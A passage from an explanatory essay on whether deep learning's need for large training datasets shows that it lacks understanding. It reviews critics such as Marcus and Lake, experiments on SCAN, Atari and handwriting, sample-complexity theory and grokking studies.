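# Deep learning's need for large datasets as evidence that it lacks understanding

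## What does it mean to say that deep learning is data hungry?

Deep learning is a method of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs are close to the correct ones. It became the dominant method after 2012, first in image and speech recognition, later in games and language. Programs at the time learned from thousands or millions of examples, in tasks where a person seems to need a handful. Several critics took this difference as a sign that something was missing. In *Deep Learning*, the psychologist Marcus (2018) listed the need for data first among ten concerns, and in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, the cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) called neural networks "notoriously data hungry".

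What this difference is evidence for depends on how one defines "data" and "understanding." Neither definition is obvious, and both sides of the debate have used the words loosely.

### How a network learns from examples

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. If the input is an image, the first layer holds its pixel values. Each unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum of those values and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. Each later layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer produces a score for each possible answer. The multipliers in the sums are called weights. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three pioneers of deep learning, compare the weights to knobs and say that a typical system of the time had hundreds of millions of them.

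Suppose the task is to sort photographs into houses, cars, people and pets. Someone first collects a large number of photographs and labels each one. Training then repeats a short cycle. The program runs a few photographs through the network and compares the scores with the labels. If a photograph of a house scores 0.2 for "house" where the target is 1, one common measure of error, half the squared difference, gives 0.32. A procedure called backpropagation works backwards through the layers and computes, for every weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight rose slightly. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

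new weight = old weight − η × ∂E/∂w

Here E is the error, w is the weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this with the next few photographs, and continues until the average error stops falling. Nobody gives it a description of what a house looks like. According to LeCun and colleagues, the early layers typically come to respond to edges, later layers to arrangements of edges, and still later ones to parts of familiar objects.

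*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network that set off the deep learning boom. The network had 60 million weights and learned from 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, or roughly 1,300 per category. On new photographs, its five best guesses missed the right label 18.9 percent of the time, a considerably lower error rate than any earlier system had achieved.

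That is about 46 weights for every training photograph. With so many weights, many different settings will reproduce the training labels, but only some of them give sensible answers on new photographs. More examples rule out more of the bad settings. Lake and colleagues attribute deep learning's need for data to this flexibility, because a method that can fit almost any relation between inputs and outputs needs a lot of evidence to find the right one.

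### Generalization and priors

Generalization means giving sensible answers on new inputs. Researchers measure it on a test set, which consists of examples they keep out of training. Marcus divides generalization into interpolation, which fills in between known examples, and extrapolation, which goes beyond the range they cover.

An experiment he ran in 1997 shows the difference. He trained small networks to reproduce numbers written in binary, using only even numbers as examples. The networks then correctly reproduced some even numbers they had not been trained on, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15 (1111 in binary), a network would answer 14 (1110). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so nothing in the training had required the last output unit to switch on. The training examples fit two rules equally well, "copy the number" and "copy every digit but the last, and put a 0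 there". A person who saw the same examples would almost certainly pick the first rule, but the networks' answers fit the second.

Since both rules fit all the examples, the choice between them depends on the learner's prior, or inductive bias, which is the set of assumptions it has before it sees the data. Engineers can build in a prior. The ImageNet network, for example, was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it can treat a circle in the top left and a circle in the bottom right as the same shape without separate examples of each. A prior can also come from earlier learning. A good prior reduces the data needed because it leaves the learner fewer possibilities to rule out, while a bad one leads the learner toward the wrong rule.

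Transfer is when earlier learning helps with a changed or different task. A network that has learned one video game may or may not learn a second one faster, and much of the argument about understanding depends on how often this happens.

### What to count

A learner is "data hungry" if its sample efficiency is low, meaning that it needs a lot of data to reach a given level of performance. Sample efficiency can depend a good deal on which level is chosen. In *HuMam* (2025), a study of training a controller for a humanoid robot, the new method reached a score of 240 after 15.8 million samples and the older method after 18.2 million, a saving of 13 percent. To reach a score of 260, the methods needed 20.2 million and 35.0 million samples, a saving of more than 40 percent.

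The unit of data also varies. In image recognition it is usually the labelled image. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 6,000 training images of each digit. In language it is the word or the token. A token is the piece of text a language model processes at a time, often a whole word or part of one. These models train by predicting the next token of ordinary text. The correct answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything, which is how the counts can grow so large. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, and the model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) on 45 trillion, a figure that includes images as well as text.

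For programs that act, researchers count experience as data. DeepMind's DQN learned Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score, using 200 million frames of each game, which Lake and colleagues convert to about 924 hours of play. AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go, started from 28.4 million positions in 160,000 games between human experts, then played 30 million games against itself. For newer systems that work through software tools, a single sample may contain many steps and thousands of tokens. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) therefore separately counts the training examples needed to reach a given accuracy and the tool calls, requests and browsing steps within each attempt.

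There is no standard way to convert between labelled photographs, tokens and hours of Atari. Even within one unit, it can be unclear what to count. DQN went back over each of its frames about eight times on average, and the ImageNet network was shown its photographs shifted, mirrored and at different brightness. Whether these repeats count as more data or as more thorough use of the same data is partly a matter of convention. The figures above exclude them.

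The comparison changes again when learning is measured in time. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, learned to play beyond the level of human world champions in days, while champions train for years, so *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it a much faster learner. The same work names the very large number of samples that such methods need for each new task as a main obstacle to general intelligence. These claims are consistent because a computer can play far more games in a day than a person can, and the critics object to the number of games.

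### All the data so far, and the data for one new task

The debate often conflates the total data a learner has received since it began learning with the additional data it needs for each new task.

DeepMind trained a new DQN network for each game, so the 924 hours of training were both the network's data for that task and all the experience it had ever had. Lake and colleagues compared them with the roughly two hours of practice that a professional gamer had on each game. But the gamer also had years of experience looking at things and handling them, and had probably played some of the same games before. The data gap, meaning the difference between how much data a person and a machine need for comparable ability, can therefore vary greatly depending on whether we count only the data for the new task or all previous experience as well for each of them.

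Training a network on more data overall can reduce the data it needs for a new task. Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2016), whose work Lake and colleagues review, trained a network to imitate expert play on 13 Atari games, with about four million frames of each. The network could then reach scores on a new game after one or two million frames that might otherwise have taken four or five million. The earlier training took about 52 million frames and saved about three million per new game, so on those figures it reduces total data use only after about 17 new games. One can correctly describe the network as about three times as efficient, counting only the data for the new game, or as more data hungry, counting all its training.

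*DexRoam* (2026), a robotics paper, added recordings of people at work to a robot's training data. On all three tasks compared, 25 demonstrations on the robot itself plus the recordings did at least as well as 50 demonstrations alone. The recordings reduced the number of robot demonstrations needed but could not replace them, since training on the recordings alone produced no successes.

Pretraining turns this trade into a general method. A model is first trained at length on a large, general body of data, before anyone has a particular task in mind. LeCun and colleagues recount that researchers revived deep networks around 2006 partly by pretraining them on unlabelled data, and that this helped most where labelled examples were scarce. By 2015, LeCun and colleagues thought only small data sets required it. Pretraining later returned on a far larger scale in language models, which made it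 famous.

Researchers usually adapted a pretrained model to a particular task by fine-tuning it, which is a second, shorter round of training that changes the model's weights, typically using thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of that task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tried to do without fine-tuning. They gave GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, a description of the task and usually 10 to 100 worked examples, all in the text it was to continue.

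Few-shot learning means performing a new task after seeing only a handful of examples. In-context learning means learning a task from examples or instructions in the model's input, without changing the model's weights. Meta-learning is the broader idea of training on many tasks so that the learner becomes quick at new ones. Brown and colleagues see pretraining as a kind of meta-learning, because a stretch of ordinary text sometimes contains the same small task several times in a row, and a model that picks up the task partway through will predict the rest better.

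"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists poor sample efficiency in pretraining among the model's limitations, since GPT-3 had seen far more text than a person sees in a lifetime. The paper separately judges that GPT-3 had moved closer to people in how much data it needed for a new task.

### Three senses of "understanding"

Critics usually say that deep learning does pattern matching instead of understanding, meaning that it responds to surface regularities in the training data without a reusable model of what produced them. Their criteria for understanding vary, sometimes within one paper.

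One sense of "understanding" is having an abstract rule. Marcus invents the word "schmister" for a sister over the age of 10 and under 21. Anyone who hears the definition can say at once whether a friend has a schmister, because the rule has variables, like the *x* in algebra, and works for anyone. Marcus's networks lacked another rule of this kind, "copy the number".

Another sense is having a model of what causes the data. Lake and colleagues use handwriting as an example. A program can sort letters by the features that examples of each letter share. It can also represent a letter as the series of pen strokes that would produce it, and use that knowledge to draw new versions of the letter or break it into strokes. In their account, learning is mainly building such models, which are used to explain and imagine things as well as predict them.

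The remaining sense is coping with changed conditions, which means only that performance holds up when the situation shifts, for instance when the paddle in a video game sits a little higher on the screen than it did in training. This is the easiest of the three to test because it doesn't require knowing what goes on inside the system.

A system can do better by one standard than by another. PhysNet, a network that Lerer, Gross and Fergus built in 2016, learned from between 100,000 and 200,000 scenes to predict whether a small tower of blocks would fall. It showed some ability to cope with changed conditions. It carried over from simulated pictures to simple photographs of real towers, where it matched people's accuracy, and to some extent from towers of two and three blocks to towers of four. But it did not simulate blocks and forces, and it predicted only whether a tower would fall. Lake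 and colleagues, who want a causal model, were impressed but unsure whether such a network could ever match the range of judgments that people make about the same tower, such as what would happen if someone glued two of the blocks together.

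## What did the critics conclude, and on what evidence?

The critics of the late 2010s rarely laid their case out premise by premise, and few of them defended all of it. The central move appears most plainly in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a study of how networks interpret commands. It notes that networks need a very large number of training examples, "which suggests that they lack compositional abilities". Compositional abilities let someone understand a new combination of familiar parts, such as a sentence they have never heard before. Pieced together from several authors, the whole argument has five steps:

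1. People learn a new concept or task from far fewer examples than a deep network needs.
2. The best explanation is that people form abstractions, such as general rules and models of cause and effect, and that networks do not.
3. More training data will not supply these abstractions. It only gives the network more cases to match.
4. Deep networks therefore match patterns and do not understand what they have learned.
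5. Because data are finite and new situations are not, progress through deep learning alone will soon reach a limit.

Counting examples can establish only the opening claim. The claim about abstractions is an inference to the best explanation, so it is weaker if something else, such as a person's earlier experience, explains the counts equally well. An experimenter can test it directly only by changing the task after training and checking whether what the network learned still applies. The claims about more data and a coming limit are predictions, and experiments on the networks of 2017 could support them only indirectly.

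### Who held which steps

Marcus came closest to holding all five, though he hedged most of them. Nine of his ten headings contain the words "thus far", as in "Deep learning thus far is data hungry". His other concerns include deep learning's poor transfer, its trouble with the nested structure of sentences, and its inability to tell causes from correlations.

Marcus argued that deep learning needs so much data because networks cannot generalize outside what he called the training space, the region around the examples they have seen. A system that can only interpolate needs examples close to every case it will handle. A person who hears the definition of the made-up word "schmister" needs one example at most, because people can already represent relations between variables. Deep learning, Marcus wrote, had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition.

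Marcus's clearest evidence for this fault was twenty years old, from 1997 networks that learned to copy even numbers but failed on odd ones. He acknowledged that these networks had at most three layers and no convolution. But adding units or layers had not helped, and neither had training the networks on odd numbers in a different context. Convolution solved the problem only for the position of a shape in an image, and he saw no comparable solution for rules in general.

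Gary Marcus granted that with infinite data and infinite computing power there might be little need for any other technique. But he objected that real data are always finite, while a language, for example, allows infinitely many sentences. He thought deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and proposed supplementing it by combining networks, which are good at perception, with symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules to variables in the way that *f = ma* holds for any mass and any acceleration. He compared deep learning to a power screwdriver, a good tool in a world that also needs hammers and wrenches.

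In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake and colleagues emphasize the knowledge people bring to a task. Infants already expect objects to be solid and to keep existing when out of sight, and understand that other people have goals and beliefs. Lake and colleagues call this knowledge "start-up software" and think that machines need something like it, along with the ability to build causal models, combine known parts into new wholes, and learn faster with each related task. They leave open whether infants are born with this knowledge or learn it very early, since either way people have it long before they first play a video game.

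The critics held the first two steps, but they did not claim that networks could never acquire the missing abilities. They expected future networks to look very different, with more structure, either built in by engineers or learned from related tasks. They said they wanted to build on the successes of neural networks.

Marcus also drew support from François Chollet, a Google engineer who wrote the widely used deep learning library Keras. Chollet said in December 2017 that for most problems that deep learning had transformed, such as vision and speech, the field had "entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". His remark concerned the pace of improvement in particular areas and implies nothing about understanding, although he later built a definition of intelligence around how efficiently a system learns.

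The other, Geoffrey Hinton, warned in a 2017 paper with Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst that convolutional networks face "exponential inefficiencies that may lead to their demise". Convolution copes with an object that moves across the image, but not with one that turns, tilts or changes size. If a network has to recognise an object at 10 angles, 10 tilts and 10 sizes, there are 1,000 combinations, and each further way of varying the object multiplies that number by 10 again. The designer must either add feature detectors for all the combinations or collect labelled examples of them. Hinton proposed a new kind of neural network, so his criticism was of one design and its need for labelled images. But he also told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation itself, again because it depends on labels.

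Others repeated the argument with fewer qualifications. Wolff (2018), in *Solutions to problems with deep learning*, endorsed Marcus's list within weeks and offered his own system as the remedy. He quoted the neuroscientist David Cox, who said that a dog detector needs thousands of pictures with dogs and thousands without, while "My daughter only had to see one dog." Tsimenidis (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, asserted every step of the argument, claiming that networks memorize their data, interpolate across the short gaps in it, and so only appear to understand. He called their failure at extrapolation "absolute" and said that more data can only widen the range within which they interpolate. He also thought that progress in the field had begun to look as if it was reaching a plateau.

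### How fast networks learned

The evidence that people need few examples came partly from infants. Marcus cites a study that he and three colleagues published in 1999, in which seven-month-olds listened for about two minutes to three-word sentences in an invented language. Some infants heard only the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga", and the others heard only ABB, such as "ga ti ti". The researchers then played sentences made of new words, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and timed how long each infant looked toward the source of the sound. In the first of three experiments, the infants looked for an average of 9.0 seconds when the pattern was unfamiliar and 6.3 seconds when it was familiar, and 15 of the 16 infants showed this preference. They could not have relied on which word usually follows which, because every word in the test was new. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that the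 infants had learned a rule with variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third". A simple neural network that the researchers trained on the same sentences could not tell the two patterns apart.

Later attempts to reproduce the effect failed. *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2022) followed the original closely in several laboratories and found no difference in looking time. *ManyBabies 3*, a looser replication with 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories, found strong evidence of no effect. Looking time is an indirect measure, so infants may have an ability that this method misses. The infant result mattered to the argument because it seemed to show rapid rule learning in people with hardly any experience. An adult could surely learn the ABA pattern from a few sentences, but would have decades of experience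 to help.

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) compared people and machines on handwriting, using 1,623 characters collected from 50 writing systems. In the main test, a person or a program saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 from that alphabet. Guessing would give an error rate of 95 percent. Forty people had an average error rate of 4.5 percent, compared with 13.5 percent for an ordinary convolutional network and 8.0 percent for a network optimized for this kind of one-example test.

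The researchers also tested their own program, Bayesian Program Learning, which had an error rate of 3.3 percent. It treats a character as a drawing procedure that chooses basic pen movements, joins them into strokes, places the strokes relative to one another, and adds a little of the wobble of a human hand. Given one image, I₁, the program searches for the procedures most likely to have produced it. For each candidate image, I₂, it then estimates P(I₂ | I₁), the probability that the same character would also produce I₂. It chooses the candidate with the highest probability.

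The researchers removed parts of the program to see how much each contributed. When they allowed only one stroke per character, so that the program could no longer build characters from parts, its errors rose to 14.0 percent, about the same as the convolutional network's. When they removed what it had learned about how examples of one character vary, errors rose to 11.0 percent. The full program could also draw new examples of a character. Human judges who saw these next to drawings by people identified the program's drawings 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

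The program with the causal model did best, which seems to support the second step strongly, but both networks also learned from a single example, with errors far below the 95 percent expected from guessing. Like the program, they had first trained on characters from 30 other alphabets. The program had an additional advantage because it learned from recordings of the pen strokes as well as from images. The difference in how much data they needed showed up in this earlier training. When the researchers cut it to five alphabets, using two different sets of five, the program's errors rose only to 4.3 and 4.0 percent, while the convolutional network's rose to 24.0 and 22.3 percent. The program needed less data because it had the better prior, much of which the researchers had supplied themselves by building in the fact that pens make letters.

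The comparison that critics cited most for sheer quantity was the Atari game Frostbite. The player builds an igloo by jumping onto ice floes that drift left and right, avoids bears and geese, and has to enter the finished igloo before the time runs out. After its 924 hours of experience, DeepMind's DQN scored less than 10 percent as much as the professional gamer who had practised for about two. Improved versions later reached 83 and 96 percent of the professional's score, but they were still slow. Lake and colleagues trace the progress of the version that reached 83 percent:

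| Hours of play | Share of the professional's score |
|---|---|
| 2 | under 3.5% |
| 116 | 19% |
| 231 | about 46% |

Random play gets about 1.5 percent, so after two hours the network had learned almost nothing. Two of the authors tried the game after watching two minutes of expert play on video. One scored 7,810 points after about 15 minutes of practice, and the other scored 6,710 after no more than 20, compared with the professional's average of 4,335. They describe these trials as informal.

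Frostbite is an extreme case, because DQN matched or beat people on 29 of the 49 games it learned but struggled with some others, including Frostbite, which requires planning several moves ahead. One objection is that the professional player had earlier experience to draw on. Lake and colleagues answer that people never start from scratch, which they think is why people learn so fast. They conclude from the learning curves alone only that people and networks "may be learning different kinds of knowledge, using different learning mechanisms, or both".

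Lake and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that the knowledge itself differs. They give a Frostbite player a new aim, such as getting the lowest possible score, touching every ice floe exactly once, or beating a friend by just a little so as not to embarrass them. A person who knows the game can attempt any of these immediately. DQN could not, because its network learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total future score to expect after taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on. These estimates all depend on the aim of scoring points, so they could all be wrong if the aim changes, whereas a model of how the floes move and what the bears do would still be correct. Lake and colleagues expected that even changing the objects' colours would ruin the network's play, but they did not test this.

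### How well the learning transferred

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, ran a similar experiment on Breakout, the Atari game in which a player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. An early DeepMind system had become famous for playing this game. According to a widely shared video, after 240 minutes of training the system "realizes" that digging a tunnel through the bricks is the best technique. Marcus objected that the system did not understand what a tunnel or a wall was, and his main evidence was the experiment by Kansky and colleagues.

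They trained A3C, a more efficient successor of DQN, on the standard game and then tested it without further training on altered versions. In one the paddle sat a few pixels higher. Another had a wall across the middle of the screen, another a group of bricks that reappeared somewhere else after each hit, and another no bricks at all but three balls to keep in the air. They compared A3C with their own system, the Schema Network, which learns rules of cause and effect between objects and plans its moves by reasoning backwards from the reward it wants. These are the average scores per game, with the spread:

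| Version | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object labels | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised paddle | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
| Middle wall | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
| Moving target | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
| Juggling | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |

The Schema Network scored 36.33 on the standard game, so raising the paddle or adding a wall made little difference to its score. The researchers also ran a more direct test of causal learning. Both systems trained on a game with randomly scattered bricks, in which bricks of six colours earned a point and bricks of two colours lost one. The researchers then put all the good bricks on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network aimed for the good side and averaged 5.77 points. A3C showed no preference for either side and averaged −3.80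 from images alone and 1.55 with object labels.

These results are weaker evidence about A3C than they first appear. Kansky and colleagues give no score for it on the standard game, so readers cannot tell how well it learned that game or how much worse it played when the game changed. It trained for 200,000 frames, about a thousandth of what DQN had for each game, although frame counts from different set-ups are only roughly comparable. The table averages its best two training runs out of five, which favours it, but the spreads are so wide that its play must have varied enormously from one game to the next. The Schema Network received a list of the objects on the screen, so it did not have to find them in the pixels. Marcus himself remarks that it apparently could not learn dozens of different games, as DeepMind's system could. The experiment does show that a system with a causal model can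 apply its knowledge to a changed game, and that A3C, trained in this way, did not.

Marcus found a similar fragility in language. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had tested sixteen networks that answered questions about short passages by picking out the relevant words. Adding one irrelevant sentence to each passage reduced the networks' average accuracy from 75 to 36 percent. One network correctly named John Elway as a winning Super Bowl quarterback, but answered incorrectly once the passage also mentioned a fictional quarterback in another game. The passages and questions were otherwise the same, so the failure had nothing to do with how many examples the networks needed to learn.

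Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, designed the most exact test of whether networks learn rules. Their thought experiment was the invented verb "to dax". Anyone who learns what it means can immediately understand "dax twice" or "sing and dax". To see whether a network could do the same, they made a miniature language, SCAN, with 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands. The network reads a command and must produce the right actions in order, so that "jump twice" gives JUMP JUMP and "jump left" gives LTURN JUMP, a left turn followed by a jump. A few rules cover everything, among them:

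translate(*x* twice) = translate(*x*) translate(*x*)

translate(*x* and *y*) = translate(*x*) translate(*y*)

Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time and dominated machine translation at the time. They tried 180 configurations and ran each five times in every experiment. The best configuration got 99.8 percent of the test commands right when these were a random fifth held back from training, but the best score was only 20.8 percent when the test commands called for longer sequences of actions than any in training.

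The remaining test came closest to "dax". During training, "jump" appeared only on its own, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in every combination. The networks were then tested on commands such as "jump twice" and "jump opposite left and run twice", and the best score was 1.2 percent. When "turn left" was the isolated command instead, the best score was 90.3 percent, because its action, LTURN, also appears in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left". The training data therefore still included examples of LTURN combined with other actions.

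One of the networks that did well on "turn left" still made 45 mistakes, all on commands that joined plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another instruction. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Lake and Baroni remark that it is hard to imagine a person who understands one and not the other.

They also looked inside a network to see why "jump" failed. A recurrent network turns each command into a list of numbers, and they compared these lists on a similarity scale where 1 means that two lists point the same way. The command closest to "run" was "look", at 0.73, while the closest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had not learned to represent "jump" as the same kind of word as "run". Its training data fit two hypotheses equally well, that "jump" is an ordinary verb and that "jump" is a special word that always stands alone.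 As with the even numbers, the network learned the one that a person would not have chosen.

Lake and Baroni raise this problem themselves and concede that the test may be "too opaque" for a model that has no other evidence about jumping. They suspected that people would pass but did not test any, and an English speaker already knows that "jump" is a verb. Other researchers soon obtained somewhat better scores. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) reports some generalization by well-tuned networks, and *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports a score of 12.5 percent on the tests that require systematic rules, which is still a failure.

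SCAN also shows that a network can learn from few examples and still transfer poorly. In a variation on the random test, Lake and Baroni trained a network on only 4 percent of the commands, about 840 of them, and it got about 93 percent of the rest right. That is efficient learning by any ordinary standard, although the network did go over the same commands many times. Yet the same kind of network could not interpret "jump twice" after training on more than ten thousand commands. In Frostbite, by contrast, the later versions of DQN eventually played almost as well as the professional, and the critics' objection was to how long they took to learn. The SCAN and Breakout results are direct evidence about whether a network has learned a rule or a causal model. The Frostbite hours are evidence only if lacking a model is the best explanation of why the network took so long.

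### Would more data have helped?

Lake and Baroni suggest that the networks' lack of rules contributes to their need for data. They repeated the "jump" test but added a few combined commands, such as "jump twice", to the training data. The best network got 38.3 percent of the other "jump" commands right after training with eight different combined commands, 77.8 percent with 16, and 88.4 percent with 32. A learner that had the rule for "twice" would need none of these examples. The network had to learn to use "jump" from examples and would presumably have to do the same for each new verb, so a large vocabulary would require a very large number of examples.

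A small translation experiment supported the same conclusion. They trained a network on 10,000 pairs of short English and French sentences, plus 1,000 copies of the pair "I am daxy" and "je suis daxiste". They then tested it on eight new sentences, such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy", and it translated one correctly. Using only 100 copies gave the same result. The network translated all eight sentences correctly when "daxy" was replaced with "tired", which appeared in 80 different constructions in the training data.

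These results support a narrower claim than the third step of the argument. Repeating the same data did not teach the networks the missing rule, but showing them a word in varied contexts brought them most of the way to correct behaviour. Variety also helped the convolutional network in the handwriting study, which made over 40 percent fewer errors on unfamiliar alphabets when it was trained on 30 alphabets instead of five. Nobody had yet tested whether a network with enough varied experience would treat every new word correctly from the first example. Lake and Baroni thought it possible, and one of their suggestions was to train a network in many different environments that follow similar rules, so that it would have to discover what the environments share.

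The prediction of a limit had the least evidence. None of these experiments measured how performance improves as data and networks grow, which one would need to know to say that progress is about to stop. Marcus relied on the remarks by Chollet and Hinton, on the persistence of problems he had raised years earlier, and on commercial disappointments such as M, a digital assistant that Facebook launched in 2015 and later scaled back. He had also anticipated a limit in 2012, just before five years of rapid progress. In 2018 he thought it was closer, but he did not say when the field would reach it or what measurement would show that it had.

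## Does needing a lot of data show a lack of understanding?

The critics infer what a network has learned from how much data it needs. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how many examples a learner needs, gives a reason to be careful about this inference. The number of examples depends heavily on how many possibilities the learner has to rule out, and two learners can start with very different sets of possibilities and finish with the same rule.

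### Counting hypotheses

Suppose a learner starts with a finite list of possible rules, H, one of which is correct. It sees examples drawn at random, crosses off every rule that gets one of them wrong, and ends by picking any rule that is left. Let ε be the tolerated error rate on new cases from the same source, and δ the tolerated chance of ending with a rule worse than that. A standard result is that this many examples are enough, where |H| is the number of rules on the list:

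m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With ε = δ = 0.05 and a list of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, rules, the formula gives about 199 examples. That is enough because a rule that is wrong in 5 percent of cases has a 95 percent chance of fitting one example, but only about 1 chance in 27,000 of fitting all 199. Even if every rule except the correct one were wrong only this often, the chance that any of them would fit all the examples would be below 4 percent.

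For a list of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules, the formula gives about 13,923 examples, 70 times as many. Yet if the correct rule is on both lists, both learners may arrive at it. If they do, they will give the same answers to every question, including questions unlike any of their examples, so no one could tell from their answers which learner needed more data.

The formula gives a number of examples that is enough, but a learner may need fewer. Suppose the learner with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules prefers the 1,024 simplest ones and turns to the rest only when none of these fits. If the correct rule is among the simple ones, 199 examples are again enough, although the learner can still represent all the others. The number of examples needed therefore depends on the learner's prior, and the number of weights in a network is a poor guide to that. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher Freeborn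 (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which networks with millions of weights memorized completely random labels, yet the same kind of network generalized well when the labels were real.

We should therefore expect a large data gap if people simply start with a better prior. The critics could answer that abstractions are what make a prior good. A learner that can represent "*x* twice" as a single rule does not have to work out what "twice" means after each verb separately. This is probably often true, but it concerns what the learner has at the start, and a learner that lacks the abstraction at first may still have it by the end of training.

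The formula does support Marcus's point that real data are finite. If the learner with the long list gets only 199 examples, as many as 2⁹⁸⁵ bad rules could, on average, fit all of them, and it has no basis for rejecting those rules. A learner that needs a lot of data is likely to fail where data are scarce. The guarantee also covers only new cases from the same source as the examples, so it doesn't apply to "jump twice" if a network has only seen "jump" alone.

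### A network that memorized first and generalized later

Some small networks have memorized their training data and later learned a general rule from the same data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to fill in missing entries in arithmetic tables. The tables used modular arithmetic, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes after 11.

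In one run, researchers trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network got nearly all of these examples right within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it did little better than guessing for the first 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after close to a million. The researchers called this late generalization "grokking".

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. Their network had one layer and learned addition modulo 113 from about 3,830 examples, 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. They examined its weights and found an algorithm that treats addition as rotation.

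Imagine a clock face with 113 hours. The number 100 is a turn of 100/113 of the circle, and 50 is a turn of 50/113. Together they make one full turn plus 37/113, so the answer is 37. The network represents each number *a* by the sine and cosine of an angle *wa*, and combines two numbers with the school identity for adding angles:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

It then scores every possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. On a single clock, the neighbouring answer, 38, would score 0.998, too close to the correct answer's 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from five clocks that turn at different speeds, so a wrong answer that scores high on one clock scores low on another.

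Nanda and colleagues checked this reading by removing parts of the network's output. Its performance dropped to chance when they removed the five frequencies, but its error fell by 70 percent when they removed everything else.

They also followed the algorithm as it formed. During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized its examples. Over the next 8,000 passes the rotation algorithm took shape, although the network still did badly on pairs it had not seen. Between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes the memorized answers faded, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. The main cause was weight decay, a setting that constantly pulls every weight slightly toward zero. The rotation algorithm needs smaller weights than memorization does, so weight decay favours it. Without this or a similar constraint, these networks never generalized.

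The network trained on the same 3,830 examples throughout. After 1,400 passes it was close to a lookup table, and after 14,000 it had a rule for the whole table, so we cannot tell from the size of the training set which of the two a network has learned. The case also shows that the formula's number can be far larger than necessary. If a learner treated every possible way of filling in the table alike, the formula would give about 1.2 million examples, nearly a hundred times the number of entries in the table.

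Power and colleagues varied the amount of training data. One of their tables gave the results of combining rearrangements of five objects. When the training data made up between 25 and 30 percent of this table, cutting them by 1 percent raised the typical training time by 40 to 50 percent, but the networks eventually reached the same accuracy. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other settings they tried, as one would expect from a better prior. But for *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, no network generalized in the time allowed, and even those trained on 95 percent of the table only memorized their training data.

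More data can even favour a general solution over memorizing. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that memorizing becomes less efficient as examples are added, while the efficiency of a general solution stays the same, so above some critical amount of data the general solution is more efficient. They confirmed four new predictions of this theory, including that a network can go from perfect back to poor generalization. In these tasks, at least, more data does more than give a network extra cases to match, contrary to the third step of the critics' argument.

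It is less clear how far this extends. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, but nobody has extracted an algorithm this complete from a large language model. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that even on modular addition, networks learned different circuits under different training settings. The rule also covers only the symbols in its table. A 114th symbol would have no place on the circle until the network was trained on it, and the SCAN networks had much the same problem with "jump".

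### A model that predicted orbits without the law of gravitation

A model can also train on a huge amount of data, predict almost perfectly, and still not learn the law behind the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens of simulated planetary orbits from 10 million solar systems. On solar systems it had never seen, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

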